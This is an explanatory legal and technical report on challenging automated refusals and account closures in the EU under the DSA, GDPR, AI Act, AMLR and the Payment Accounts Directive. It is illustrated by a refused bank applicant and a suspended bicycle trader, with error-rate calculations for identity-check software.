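He learns which measure the platform took and almost nothing else. He might suspect a copyright complaint about his photographs, a hacker or a jealous competitor, and he would not think of sending receipts. People whom Meta has suspended have complained of similarly unexplained decisions. A compliant notice could read:

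> On 3 December 2026 we closed your account in all countries, with no end date. During a routine scan, our software found four listings for used bicycles that nobody had reported. The software also decided to close the account, and no employee looked at the listings first. Section 5 of our terms bans the sale of stolen goods. We applied it because none of the four bicycles had a visible frame number and all cost far less than usual for their model. You can complain to us through the link below without logging in, take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, or go to court.

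Tomasz can now explain that he repainted the frames, which hid the numbers, and that his prices are low because he buys broken bicycles and repairs them himself. He can send the receipts along with close-up photographs of the numbers. He also knows that no person has yet looked at his listings, which is worth mentioning in his complaint.

The second notice is hardly longer than many standard emails, and the platform's system must already hold most of its contents. The sentence about frame numbers and prices is the difficult part. If the classifier gives only a probability of fraud, the platform has to find out what drove it before it can tell anyone.

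### The objection that reasons help fraudsters

A bicycle thief could use the same notice to avoid detection by photographing a frame number and raising the price next time. If a bank tells a forger exactly which security feature gave a fake passport away, the forger can correct it. Companies and potential fraud victims therefore both have an interest in keeping some details back.

The DSA takes account of this in two ways. The exception for deceptive high-volume commercial content means that a platform need not give reasons to a spam network, although Husovec considers the exception narrow because it would not usually cover war propaganda, which is not commercial. For everyone else, the phrase "as reasonably possible under the given circumstances" gives the platform some discretion over how much detail to provide. The platform could tell Tomasz that his prices were unusually low without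 revealing the exact threshold. But it would have to tell him that it suspected theft, because he could not otherwise use his right to complain.

The GDPR provisions on access contain no general exemption for fraud detection. A company does not have to disclose its full algorithm, and if its detection rules are a trade secret, it can ask an authority or court to weigh the interests, as in Dun & Bradstreet. The Court dealt only with trade secrets and other people's data in that case, so extending its answer to fraud prevention is an inference, though a fairly natural one where the rules are valuable because they are secret. Article 23 also allows legislation to restrict the right of access where necessary and proportionate. Alvarez & Marsal's *Privacy in the Banking Sector* (2023), a consultancy's note, mentions that banks have long cited one such limit, the ban on "tipping off" customers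 under suspicion. That ban concerns suspected financial crime, so it does not cover the rejection of a passport photograph for being blurred.

The objection is stronger against disclosing thresholds and weights than against disclosing the ground of a decision. Telling Mehret that her selfie did not match her passport would reveal little that an impostor did not already know. Secrecy also harms genuine users like Mehret, who has only one passport and one face, more than organised fraudsters, who can submit fifty altered documents and learn from which ones pass.

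### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person a separate right to obtain from the deployer of an AI system "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

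Under Article 86(3), the right to an explanation applies only where EU law does not already provide it. The law firm Clyde & Co argues in *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025) that Article 86 can still cover decisions outside Article 22 GDPR. For instance, a bank employee might consider an AI credit score, weigh it against other evidence and refuse a loan. The decision may fall outside Article 22 because of the employee's influence, but the applicant could still demand an explanation under Article 86, since Annex III includes systems that assess creditworthiness.

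The limit to high-risk systems probably excludes both Mehret and Tomasz. Annex III leaves out biometric systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as the one that compared Mehret's selfie with her passport. It also exempts fraud detection from the entry on creditworthiness, and it does not list content moderation.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The postponement of the high-risk rules to December 2027 covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in *Digital Omnibus AI*. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its date did not obviously move. But the postponed rules include Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, and a deployer can argue that without it no system yet counts as high-risk under Annex III. The loan applicant would then have to wait until December 2027. The applicant could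 reply that Annex III is already part of the Act and names credit scoring, but a bank is unlikely to accept this before a court rules.

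## How automated identity checks work and why they refuse genuine people

The bank's software probably ran several tests before it refused Mehret. Vendors combine them in different ways, but a typical remote check has these steps:

| Step | Input | Output | Typical causes of a false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image capture | Photographs of the document; a selfie or short video | Usable images, or a request to try again | Poor camera, glare or dim light; blindness or a tremor that makes it hard to line up the picture |
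| Document reading and authenticity tests | Document images, sometimes data from a passport chip | Name, birth date and document number; an authenticity score | Worn document; unfamiliar document type |
| Face comparison | Selfie and document portrait | Similarity score | Old portrait, changed appearance, badly lit selfie |
| Liveness test | Selfie or video, sometimes of a requested movement | Score for whether a live person is present | Facial paralysis or limited movement; poor camera |
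| List screening | Name, birth date, nationality | No match, or possible matches | Shared name; name transliteration |
| Risk score | Earlier results, plus data on the phone, address and behaviour | Estimated risk | New phone number, recent move, shared address |
| Final decision | All scores and matches | Accept, refuse or refer to an employee | A rule that refuses doubtful cases outright |

To test a document, the software first identifies its type, then reads the text and checks for the fonts, patterns and layout that a genuine specimen should have. It needs good examples of each type, and a vendor serving Dutch banks has probably seen far more Dutch passports than Eritrean ones. Performance can also vary within one country. In a US government test of 12 document checkers, it varied with the state that issued the card and the phone used to photograph it, according to *Understanding the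 results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, a trade news report from Biometric Update.

List screening compares the applicant with people under sanctions, people in prominent public office and, at some banks, suspected fraudsters. The software has to accept near matches because a listed person's name may have several spellings. Mehret's name is originally written in the Ge'ez script, and one clerk might spell it Mehret and another Mihret. Eritreans also generally use their father's first name where a Dutch form expects a surname, so many unrelated people share the same combination of names. If the list entry has no birth date, the software may be unable to tell her from a namesake, though an employee who can look up the rest of the entry often could.

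The bank decides what happens to doubtful cases, and the detailed rules under the AMLR will influence that choice. AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, is drafting those rules. Its consultation text, *Article 7 Verification measures conducted on a non-face-to-face basis* (2026), makes electronic identification the normal method for remote customers. A bank could use a photographed passport only if electronic identification is unavailable or the bank cannot reasonably expect it. People who have just arrived in a country often have no electronic identification, so they would have to use the photographed passport, which involves cameras and face matching.

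The same text requires the remote process to stop, where applicable, if the connection fails or there are "any doubts regarding the identity" of the person. The bank may then let the customer visit a branch instead of refusing them, but refusal is cheaper. To reduce financial exclusion, a recital in the consultation text, AMLA's *Preamble Recitals* (2026), would let banks use "other credible means" to obtain the required information about asylum seekers, refugees, homeless people and others who cannot produce standard documents. AMLA revised the text after receiving 325 responses and completed its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026) on 30 September, for submission to the Commission.

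### False rejection, false acceptance and the threshold

A false acceptance, the opposite of a false rejection, occurs when the system accepts an impostor, a forged document or an attempt to fool the camera. The company can make one error less common by moving a threshold, but this makes the other more common.

Face comparison software turns each face into a template, a numerical description of its features, and calculates a similarity score for two templates. It treats the faces as a match if the score reaches a set threshold. Suppose the bank sets the threshold at 0.80 and Mehret's selfie, taken in a dim kitchen, scores 0.77 against her passport. The software rejects her. If the bank lowers the threshold to 0.75, she passes, but so does a woman who scores 0.76 with a stolen passport.

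*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of AI models on face verification, gives the usual definitions for a threshold τ:

- The **false match rate** is the proportion of impostor pairs (photographs of two different people) that score τ or higher.
- The **false non-match rate** is the proportion of genuine pairs (two photographs of the same person) that score below τ.

Raising τ lowers the first rate or leaves it unchanged, and raises the second or leaves it unchanged. To improve both, the company needs better software or better pictures.

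With good pictures, a strict threshold can still accept nearly all genuine users. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) set four commercial algorithms to false match rates between one in 1,000 and one in a million, using passport-style images of about 2,100 people. At every setting, each algorithm rejected at most 1% of genuine pairs. Mehret's kitchen selfie is a harder case, and a strict threshold rejects more genuine users when many of them send pictures like hers.

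### Why most refusals can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate identity check can refuse more genuine people than fraudsters, because far more genuine people apply. Suppose 100,000 people apply for an account and 1,000 of them are fraudsters. If the check catches 95% of the fraudsters and wrongly refuses 2% of the genuine applicants, it refuses 950 fraudsters and 1,980 genuine people.

| | Refused | Accepted | Total |
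|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent applicants | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Genuine applicants | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,930 | 97,070 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,930 refusals, 1,980 are wrong, or about 68%. A bank could truthfully advertise that its system catches 95% of fraud and accepts 98% of genuine customers, even though about two in three of the people it turned away would be genuine. If it recorded every refusal as suspected fraud, most of those records would be false.

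The share of refusals that are wrong depends heavily on how common fraud is. If 10,000 of the 100,000 applicants were fraudulent, the same system would refuse 9,500 fraudsters and 1,800 genuine people, so only 16% of refusals would be wrong. A vendor that tests its product on a sample containing many fakes can therefore lead a bank to greatly overestimate how often a refusal is correct.

Now suppose the bank relaxes its thresholds, so that the system catches 90% of fraudsters and wrongly refuses 1% of genuine applicants. It then accepts 50 more fraudsters and refuses 990 fewer genuine people. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a fraudulent account costs, and the bank bears more of that cost than of Mehret's missing wages.

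The bank could also keep the strict thresholds and refer the 2,930 failed applications to employees. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 490 hours for 100,000 applications. Staff would look at only 3% of the files, which supports Mehret's argument that the bank does not need to leave refusals to software alone. The employees would make mistakes too, so some of the 1,980 genuine applicants would still be refused.

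### Measured error rates

The US Department of Homeland Security tested the main components separately in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), at a facility in Maryland. The department published the results without vendors' names, but some vendors have identified themselves.

In the face comparison test, 1,632 volunteers tried 16 systems on three models of smartphone, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. The document test covered seven systems and used genuine American identity cards and fraudulent ones from a Homeland Security laboratory. Microblink, which took part, puts the number of documents at more than 2,000, from 24 states, in *Separating Signal from Noise*. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* mentions only Maryland and California.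 The liveness test covered six active systems, which ask the user to do something, and 12 passive ones, which only analyse the image. Biometric Update reports the liveness results in *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* and covers the face comparisons in *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

| RIVR system | Genuine cases wrongly rejected | False cases wrongly accepted |
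|---|---|---|
| Document check, system 5 | 0.6% | 13.8% |
| Document check, system 4 | over 97% | over 10% |
| Face comparison, Paravision | under 0.08% | under 0.01% |
| Face comparison, Shufti | under 0.68% | under 0.01% |
| Passive liveness, Paravision | under 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Active liveness, Idemia | 4.8% | 3.3% |

Document checking was the weakest component. Four of the seven systems rejected too many genuine documents to meet the department's minimum standard, five accepted too many fakes, and only one met the standard on both measures. System 4 rejected nearly every genuine document and still accepted more than a tenth of the fakes.

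The best face comparison systems made almost no errors, but three of the 16 rejected more than half of the genuine pairs. Yevgeniy Sirotin, a researcher at the test facility, suggested that the way those vendors had configured their systems or processed the images might explain the rejections. A separate study for the US General Services Administration tested five products on nearly 4,000 volunteers. Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective if you pick the right vendor* reports that one product had a false negative rate of 53.1%, plus or minus 8.2 points. Mehret's chances of passing may therefore depend more on her bank's choice of vendor, which she has no say in, than on how carefully she holds her phone.

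The results for liveness tests fell in between. Eight of the 12 passive systems met at least the minimum standard for genuine users, but only one of those eight also met it for attacks. Attackers may hold up a photograph, replay a video, wear a mask or feed in artificial images, and a vendor that makes its test stricter to stop them risks rejecting more genuine users. One active system stopped every attack in the trial but slightly exceeded the 5% limit on rejecting genuine users.

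An applicant must pass every step, so each step adds wrongful refusals. If the document check, face comparison and liveness test each wrongly reject 2% of genuine people, independently of one another, about 5.9% of genuine people (1 − 0.98³) fail at least one. In the example of 100,000 applicants, wrongful refusals would rise from 1,980 to about 5,800. If the system still caught 950 fraudsters, 86% of all refusals would be wrong.

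Allowing a second attempt reduces the share of genuine people refused when the cause was chance, such as a reflection on the plastic, but does little when the cause persists. Mehret failed three times, which suggests that the software could not handle her passport or had matched her to a record. RIVR used American cards, so its results are not much help in deciding which.

### Differences by skin tone, age and sex

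An average false rejection rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose one in 20 of the 99,000 genuine applicants belongs to a group with a false rejection rate of 10%. The system then refuses 495 of the group's 4,950 people. If it refuses about 1.6% of everyone else, the total is still 1,980 and the overall rate is still 2%, but the group receives a quarter of the wrongful refusals.

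Such gaps exist in some products and not in others. The General Services Administration study tested five products and compared results by age, gender, race or ethnicity, and skin tone. Two products gave equitable results across all groups, and two performed poorly for at least one group. In RIVR, a couple of vendors' software had demographic differences even before it compared faces, when extracting the portrait from the identity card, while most had consistently low failure rates for everyone.

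NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, part of the US standards institute's continuing evaluation of face recognition, reports that false non-matches depend strongly on the photograph. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, overexposure can wash out fair skin, and a fixed camera may catch very tall or short people at a bad angle. Better cameras and clear instructions can therefore reduce these errors without changing the algorithm. Filtering out low-quality photos at capture may not help, since NIST warns elsewhere that image-quality thresholds could themselves reject some groups more often.

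False match rates differ between demographic groups even when the pictures are excellent. According to NIST, an algorithm may give generally higher similarity scores to different people within one group, for instance because its training data contained too few of them. In RIVR, the median system made false matches about 11 times as often when the impostor was demographically similar to the real person. In a one-to-one check, this would give someone who resembles Mehret a better chance of opening an account with her stolen passport, but it would not cause her to be refused.

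The effect reverses if the bank also searches for her selfie in a collection of known fraudsters' faces, because a false match then counts against her. If the software compares her with 10,000 faces one by one, and each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is about 1%. That chance would be higher if the collection contained many women of her age and region of origin. NIST cautions that some search algorithms do not make a series of separate comparisons, so a company has to measure their errors directly.

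### Biometric verification under the AI Act

The AI Act's oversight rules will not apply to Mehret's face check, because the high-risk list leaves out biometric verification. The Act defines this as an automated one-to-one comparison of someone's biometric data with data provided earlier. The list does include remote biometric identification, which identifies people by searching a database, without their active involvement. According to Recital 17, verification is likely to have only a minor impact on fundamental rights compared with remote identification, which can process the data of large numbers of people.

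That is a good reason to treat surveillance more strictly. A camera in a railway station may scan everyone who walks past, whereas Mehret took her own selfie and knew what it was for. The exclusion also spares the makers of phone locks and office doors burdensome duties. But the recital compares how systems collect data, with little about what happens when they reject a genuine user. Someone whose phone does not recognise her can type a code instead, while Mehret is left without an account.

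Because of the exclusion, the vendor has no duty under Article 14 to design the face check for human oversight, and the bank has no duty under Article 26 to assign competent, trained people to oversee it. The vendor also doesn't have to examine its training data for bias under Article 10 or declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use under Article 15. A bank that wants false rejection rates by age or skin tone has to require them in its contract. A fraud score is unlikely to make these duties apply, because financial fraud detection has a separate exemption.

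The exclusion covers only systems whose sole purpose is verification. If the vendor added a feature to infer from Mehret's face whether she was nervous, it would be supplying emotion recognition, which is on the high-risk list. A search through fraudsters' faces is harder to classify. It is not verification, because it is not a one-to-one comparison, but it may not be remote identification either, because Mehret takes an active part by submitting her selfie.

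The bank's duties under Article 22 GDPR and, later, Article 76(5) of the AMLR apply whether or not the software is classed as high-risk. They cover the decision about Mehret, including her right to challenge it, but leave the accuracy of the vendor's product largely to the bank and to supervisory rules on monitoring these tools.

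## Challenging a refused identity check or a closed account

Mehret wants someone at the bank to look at her passport again and open the account. From 10 July 2027, Article 76(5) AMLR will entitle applicants like her to have the decision explained and to challenge it. In December 2026, she still has to rely on the GDPR together with the right to a basic payment account, which she can claim whether or not software made the decision.

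### The conditions in Article 76(5) AMLR

Article 76(5) allows banks and other obliged entities to adopt decisions resulting from automated processes or AI systems, subject to conditions on the data used, human intervention and the customer's right to challenge the decision.

Point (a) limits the system to data that the bank obtained under Chapter III of the European Union's regulation, which deals with customer due diligence. That includes Mehret's name, birth date, nationality and passport, and what she has told the bank about her job and income. A record of how she types or holds her phone is harder to include, unless the bank can show that it collected the record for due diligence.

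It is unclear whether a bank's automated process may use warnings from other banks. Article 75 lets firms share information about customers in partnerships. Because that article belongs to Chapter VI, point (a) excludes shared warnings from the automated process on a literal reading, though a bank could argue that it obtained the warning to carry out its Chapter III checks. Either way, the bank must make its own assessment of the warning before acting on it. If the warning contributes to a refusal, the bank must also record that it came from a partnership. Under Recital 147, firms should not deny anyone basic financial services on the basis of such exchanges.

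Article 76(2) adds conditions for special categories of data, such as the biometric data used in a face match. The data must be accurate and up to date, and the bank may not use them to make decisions that would lead to biased and discriminatory outcomes. If the bank's software rejected dark-skinned applicants much more often than others, Mehret could rely on this rule as well as on the Charter.

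Point (b) requires "meaningful human intervention" in refusals and closures, decisions in the customer's favour, and decisions to raise or lower the level of checks. Suppose the software puts Mehret in a higher risk class and requests six months of payslips. Under Article 22 GDPR, she would have to show that the extra paperwork significantly affected her, but point (b) has no such threshold.

Under point (c), the customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it. The word "customer" must include people the bank turned away, because point (b) refers to a decision to refuse a business relationship "with a customer". A bank would therefore have a weak argument if it objected that Mehret never became a customer, even though Article 76(2) mentions "customers or prospective customers" and point (c) only "the customer".

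The bank cannot send her to its vendor either, because Article 18(3) prohibits a bank from outsourcing decisions on whether to enter into a business relationship or on a customer's risk profile. The vendor may still compare the photographs, but the bank must be able to show its supervisor that it understands the reasoning behind the vendor's work.

| | Article 22 GDPR | Article 76(5) AMLR |
|---|---|---|
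| Decisions covered | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Resulting from automated processes or AI systems |
| Data | General GDPR rules, with an extra condition for special categories | Only data obtained through customer due diligence |
| Human intervention | Usually at the person's request | In every listed decision, or only on request (disputed) |
| Explanation | Mainly through the right of access in Article 15 | Stated in the article itself |
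| Challenge | Right to contest the decision | Right to challenge, except in relation to a suspicion report |
| Time limit for a reply | One month, extendable by two | None stated in the article |

### Whether a person must intervene in every decision

The wording of point (b) suggests that a person must take part in every decision on its list. It covers "any decision" of the listed kinds, and the intervention has to ensure that "such a decision" is accurate and appropriate, which is easier to do before the decision takes effect. Under point (c), the customer "may" obtain an explanation and "may" challenge the decision. Point (b) has no such wording, so the human intervention does not seem to depend on a request. Recital 150 supports this reading because it makes the AMLR safeguards apply in addition to those of data protection law. If point (b) only required intervention on request, it would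 add little to Article 22(3) GDPR.

A bank can argue that a decision is already "subject to" human intervention if the customer can ask a person to change it. According to Recital 150, obliged entities should be able to adopt processes that enable automated individual decision-making "as set out under Article 22". The list in point (b) covers nearly every important decision about a customer, so if a person had to be involved in each one, few important decisions could be solely automated. A large bank can also argue that it couldn't cope with that. Nonnemann writes in *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing* that manual review of every customer or transaction is no longer realistic for large financial institutions.

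In the earlier example of 100,000 applications, reviewing only the refusals took about 490 hours. Reviewing every application at the same ten minutes each would take almost 16,700 hours, roughly a year's work for ten people. Among the approvals, employees would look through more than 1,900 genuine files for each fraudster the software had missed, and few people stay attentive for that long. The bank could cut the time to a minute per approval, but then it might struggle to call the intervention meaningful.

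These figures are a good argument against reviewing every approval, but not against reviewing every refusal. However, the text does not distinguish between the two, and taken alone it better supports involving a person in every listed decision. A cautious bank would at least have an employee consider each refusal and closure before it takes effect, though leaving approvals to software would still carry a legal risk.

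Official guidance has not settled the question, and Article 76 does not require AMLA to issue guidelines on it. The draft guidelines that AMLA (2026) put out for consultation from June to September cover the monitoring of existing customers, so they are unlikely to include a rule on refused applicants. The joint guidelines with the EDPB that AMLA (2026) announced in July concern information-sharing partnerships under Article 75.

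Mehret cannot rely on either reading until July 2027. The GDPR and the Dutch legislation implementing the older directive still govern her case. When Article 76(5) begins to apply, she will keep her safeguards under Article 22 GDPR.

### Suspicion reports and the ban on tipping off

The right to an explanation and a challenge has an exception for reports under Article 69 AMLR. A bank that suspects money laundering or another crime must report it to the financial intelligence unit (FIU), the national body that analyses such reports. Article 73, the ban on tipping off, then forbids the bank to tell the customer that it has made or will make a report, that it has assessed her transactions for one, or that an analysis of possible money laundering is taking place or might do so. Dutch banks already work under a similar ban from the older directive.

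The ban protects investigations, because a launderer who learns of a report can move the money before the authorities freeze it. Recital 145 also cites the need to protect the customer's reputation, since a suspicion is not proof of a crime.

If a failed identity check prevents a bank from completing its due diligence, Article 21 requires it to refuse the customer and consider reporting her. A bank can consider a report without suspecting a crime, and a blurred passport photograph gives little ground for suspicion. The bank can tell Mehret that it could not read her passport, or that the software found too little similarity between the two pictures. It can also tell her which other documents it accepts and how to reach an employee. None of this reveals whether the bank has considered or sent a report.

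Banks have a reason to prefer vague messages. If a bank explained ordinary refusals in detail and said nothing only when it had reported someone, that person could infer the report from the silence. Sending everyone the same empty message prevents this, but it denies all genuine applicants an explanation to keep a few reports secret. The bank could instead state the due diligence ground whenever there is one. An applicant whose passport failed the authenticity test would learn that the bank could not verify the document, and this would be true whether or not the bank had also reported a suspected forgery.

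This does not work when the suspicion is the only ground. If the bank closes an account because of a pattern of payments that it has reported, giving any specific reason might reveal the report. The exception in Article 76(5)(c) applies "in relation to a report", which suggests that the customer can still dispute the closure itself, though in practice she would have to do so without knowing why the bank closed the account.

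Recital 157 recognises that legislation may restrict the customer's access to data connected with a report, but she can ask the data protection authority to check whether the bank processed her data lawfully. The authority should then be able to tell her that it has made the necessary checks and whether the processing was lawful. She would not learn the bank's reasons, but someone outside the bank would have seen the file. She is unlikely to get compensation for the report itself, because Article 72 protects a bank that reports in good faith from liability of any kind, even if no crime took place. The protection covers sending information to the FIU and does not mention the decision to refuse or close an account.

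### The right to a basic payment account

The Payment Accounts Directive (2014/92/EU) gives every consumer who legally resides in the EU the right to open and use a payment account with basic features. The account allows deposits, withdrawals, transfers, direct debits and card payments, which is all Mehret needs for her wages and rent. Each member state decides whether all its banks must offer the account or only a sufficient number of them.

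Under Article 16(4) of the directive, a bank must refuse to open an account if doing so would breach anti-money-laundering rules. According to a law-firm analysis (Mondaq, 2026), recitals limit this ground by barring banks from using the rules as a pretext to reject customers who bring in little money, or from refusing someone because verification is costly or difficult. When a bank refuses, Article 16(7) requires it to inform the consumer of the refusal and the specific reason immediately and in writing, unless disclosure would undermine national security or the anti-money-laundering rules. The message on Mehret's phone, which gave no reason, would not meet this standard.

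The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the limits of refusing a basic account in June 2026, in Case C-81/24, *Jenec*. According to its press release, *Banking services* (2026), a Slovenian bank refused a man a basic account in 2022 because he was on a sanctions list of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury. No court had convicted him of the offence behind the listing, and neither the United Nations, the EU nor Slovenia had imposed sanctions on him.

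The Court held that a listing by a third country does not automatically prohibit a bank from accepting a customer. The bank may treat the listing as one relevant factor, but it must assess the risk that this particular person would launder money or finance terrorism. It must also consider that a basic account carries less risk because its uses are limited. The bank may refuse only if it finds, after that assessment, that it could not manage the risk effectively through measures proportionate to its nature and size. The Slovenian court still has to decide the man's case.

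The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had asked which due diligence step the bank could not complete. Chambers' *Jenec the limits of automatic de-risking in EU banking law* explains that the Court looked for an individual, documented assessment, and that a file recording only "OFAC listed" may not be enough. According to the commentary, which is by lawyers in Cyprus, the file should show the likely use of the account, the customer's explanations, the controls the bank considered and why they would not have worked.

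*Jenec* was about a sanctions list, so applying it to a failed face match is an inference. The bank can reasonably respond that it must refuse a customer whose identity it cannot verify, however low the risk. A second Chambers article on the Advocate General's opinion notes that nobody in the Slovenian case doubted who the customer was. Mehret can answer that the bank is still able to verify her even though the software failed. An employee could compare her face with her passport in a few minutes, and the directive does not accept difficulty or cost as a reason not to. Her argument seems strong, at least against a bank that has branches or offers video calls.

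If the cause was a possible match on a list, *Jenec* helps Mehret more directly. A bank may not refuse someone merely because a foreign list names him, so it could hardly refuse her for sharing a name with someone on that list. EU sanctions are different because the bank has to apply them, but it would still have to establish that she was the person listed.

### The European Banking Authority's guidelines

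The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that coordinates banking supervision, addresses automated refusals more explicitly than the directive does. Its *Guidelines on policies and controls for the effective management of money laundering* (2023) cover "de-risking", in which banks turn away individual customers or whole groups whom they associate with a higher risk of money laundering. Under the guidelines, a bank that opens basic accounts online should make sure that its digital systems "do not produce automated rejections", because the EBA considers such rejections to conflict with the directive.

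For refusals of basic accounts, this already leads to much the same result as the stricter reading of Article 76(5)(b), because software is not allowed to make the final decision. But it covers only basic accounts, and Mehret applied for an ordinary current account, so she would be wise to ask specifically for a basic one. Under the guidelines, banks should also consider the basic account as one option when they want to limit a customer's services.

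Other parts of the guidelines apply to all accounts. A bank should distinguish the risk of a category from the risk of an individual in it, so it should not refuse Eritreans as a group. Before rejecting an applicant, it should consider every mitigating measure it could reasonably apply, such as closer monitoring or a limit on transfers. It should document the refusal and the reason. When it informs the applicant of the refusal, it must also tell her that she can contact the competent authority or an alternative dispute resolution body, and give her the contact details.

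The guidelines require banks to plan for people who have good reasons for lacking standard documents. For an asylum seeker, a bank could accept an up-to-date document from a national or local authority that shows the person's full name and date of birth. For a refugee or someone without a fixed address, it might accept an expired identity document, or papers from social services or an organisation such as the Red Cross. Banks can accept these alternatives only if national law permits them, and some countries may be stricter.

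Banks and supervisors must make every effort to comply with the guidelines, but a customer cannot enforce them as she could a statute. Mehret can use them mainly as evidence of what a supervisor expects. AMLA and the EBA must issue joint guidelines on basic accounts and de-risking by 10 July 2027, and it is not yet clear whether these will repeat the sentence on automated rejections.

### From refusal to an account

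Mehret's best first step is a written request that combines these rights. She could send the bank this letter:

> Your app refused my application on 1 December 2026 without giving a reason. I live legally in the Netherlands and would like to open a payment account with basic features. Please have an employee compare my passport with my face, at a branch or by video call. I attach my residence permit and my employment contract. If you still refuse, please give me the specific reason in writing and tell me where I can complain. Please also send me a copy of my personal data, including the result of each check.

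Under Article 16(3) of the directive, the bank must open or refuse a basic account within ten business days of receiving a complete application. The bank may take a month to answer the request for data, but the data could matter if the bank refuses again.

The employee's next step depends on why the check failed. If the software could not read the passport, the employee can examine the original, or read its chip if it has one. Her residence permit also helps, because staff at a Dutch bank see far more residence permits than Eritrean passports. If the face comparison failed, the employee should see her in person or on video, because a second photograph from the same phone would add little. If her name resembled one on a list, she can give her place of birth and previous addresses to show that she is someone else.

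The bank might also open an account with restrictions. For particularly vulnerable customers, the EBA's guidelines suggest that banks consider refusing an overdraft, capping monthly turnover or limiting transfers outside the EU. Mehret could still receive her wages in an account with a reasonable cap. A limit on foreign transfers would hurt her more if she sends money to relatives, which the bank should take into account. From July 2027, Article 23(3) AMLR will also allow a bank to open an account before it has verified the customer, provided that no transactions take place until it has. She could then give her employer an account number while she waits, but she could not yet receive wages.

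If the bank refuses again, Mehret can use its complaints procedure and then turn to a financial ombudsman, a supervisor or a court. She should keep the original message, the second refusal and copies of everything she sent.

An approval does not necessarily clear the record of earlier refusals. Article 77 AMLR will require banks to keep due diligence documents for five years from a refusal, so a request to erase the file would probably fail. She can still have inaccurate data corrected under Article 16 GDPR. The bank may keep the entry "applicant failed face comparison on 1 December" because it is accurate, but "suspected identity fraud" would be inaccurate once an employee has confirmed who she is. Article 19 GDPR then requires the bank to tell everyone who received the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the bank had shared a warning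 about her, the correction could determine whether the next bank accepts her.

### Business accounts and marketplace traders

The right to a basic account belongs to consumers, so Tomasz cannot use it for his bicycle shop. If his bank closed his business account in or after July 2027, Article 76(5) would apply, because it covers decisions about continuing a relationship as well as starting one. He could get an explanation and challenge the decision, but he would have no right to an account.

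The Netherlands plans to fill this gap with a statutory right to a basic business account, and a court has already considered the plan in a ruling. *Rechter houdt bankrekening Gazprom bij ING open* (2026), by the campaign group Human Rights in Finance.EU, reports on the ruling, which the Amsterdam court gave on 19 October. ING wanted to close the account of a Dutch company in the Gazprom group because of the company's Russian ties, the risk of sanctions and the bank's reputation. The company was on no EU or Dutch sanctions list, the case had revealed no concrete money-laundering risk, and fifteen other banks had refused the company. The judge recognised that ING had weighty interests, but barred it from closing the account while the company had no other bank. According to the group, the planned right was decisive. The case involved no automated decision, and a summary ruling about a company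 refused by fifteen banks may not help a trader who has not tried a second bank.

Without a payment account, Tomasz would also have trouble selling on an online marketplace. Article 30 DSA requires platforms on which consumers can conclude contracts with traders to collect the following from each trader before he may sell there: his contact details, a copy of his identity document or an electronic identification, his payment account details, any trade register number, and a declaration that he will only offer lawful products. The platform must then make its best efforts to assess whether the information is reliable and complete.

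This check resembles the one that Mehret failed, and it can go wrong for similar reasons. Suppose Tomasz applies to a marketplace while his social media account is closed, and the marketplace's software rejects him because the trade register still shows his old workshop. Article 30(4) of the DSA lets a trader whom a platform refuses or suspends under these rules use the platform's complaints system under Article 20 and an out-of-court dispute settlement body under Article 21. Without Article 30(4), it would be doubtful whether the DSA's complaint rules covered Tomasz, because he has not posted any content for the marketplace to moderate.

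If the platform has reason to believe that the details of a trader already selling there are inaccurate or out of date, it must first ask the trader to correct them. It suspends the trader only if the trader fails to do so, and the suspension ends once the trader has complied.

Article 30 does not cover a buyer who fails an identity check, and it exempts marketplaces that are micro or small enterprises. It probably does not cover Tomasz's old account either, if the social network only let him advertise and agree prices by message. His complaint about the account's closure depends on the DSA's general rules on content moderation.

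### Evidence on wrongful refusals and closures

Nobody appears to have published a reliable figure for how many genuine people European banks refuse or cut off by mistake. The DSA requires platforms to report how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse, but the AMLR has no equivalent for banks. Article 21(3) of the AMLR will require banks to record their refusals and the reasons for them, and supervisors will be able to see those records, but the public will not. Member states report to the Commission the proportion of basic account applications that banks refuse, but that figure includes justified refusals and doesn't separate decisions made by software from those made by employees.

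The available evidence shows that the problem exists, but not how large it is. The EBA found in 2022 that de-risking affected many kinds of customers across the EU, and it described a growing number of individuals who had difficulty opening an account. It also warned that rejected customers may move to payment channels with less monitoring, which would make money laundering harder to detect. Refusing too many genuine people can therefore undermine the purpose of the check.

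Some of the most recent criticism comes from the Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on legislation. In advice published in August and quoted by the Dutch campaign group Privacy First (2026), the Council cited research showing that financial institutions sometimes discriminate against members of the public, and noted that a person without a current account cannot participate fully in society. It said it was unclear how the new rules against discrimination would work in practice and who would monitor them. According to Privacy First, a Court of Audit report from March also found no evidence that banks' anti-money-laundering work is effective.

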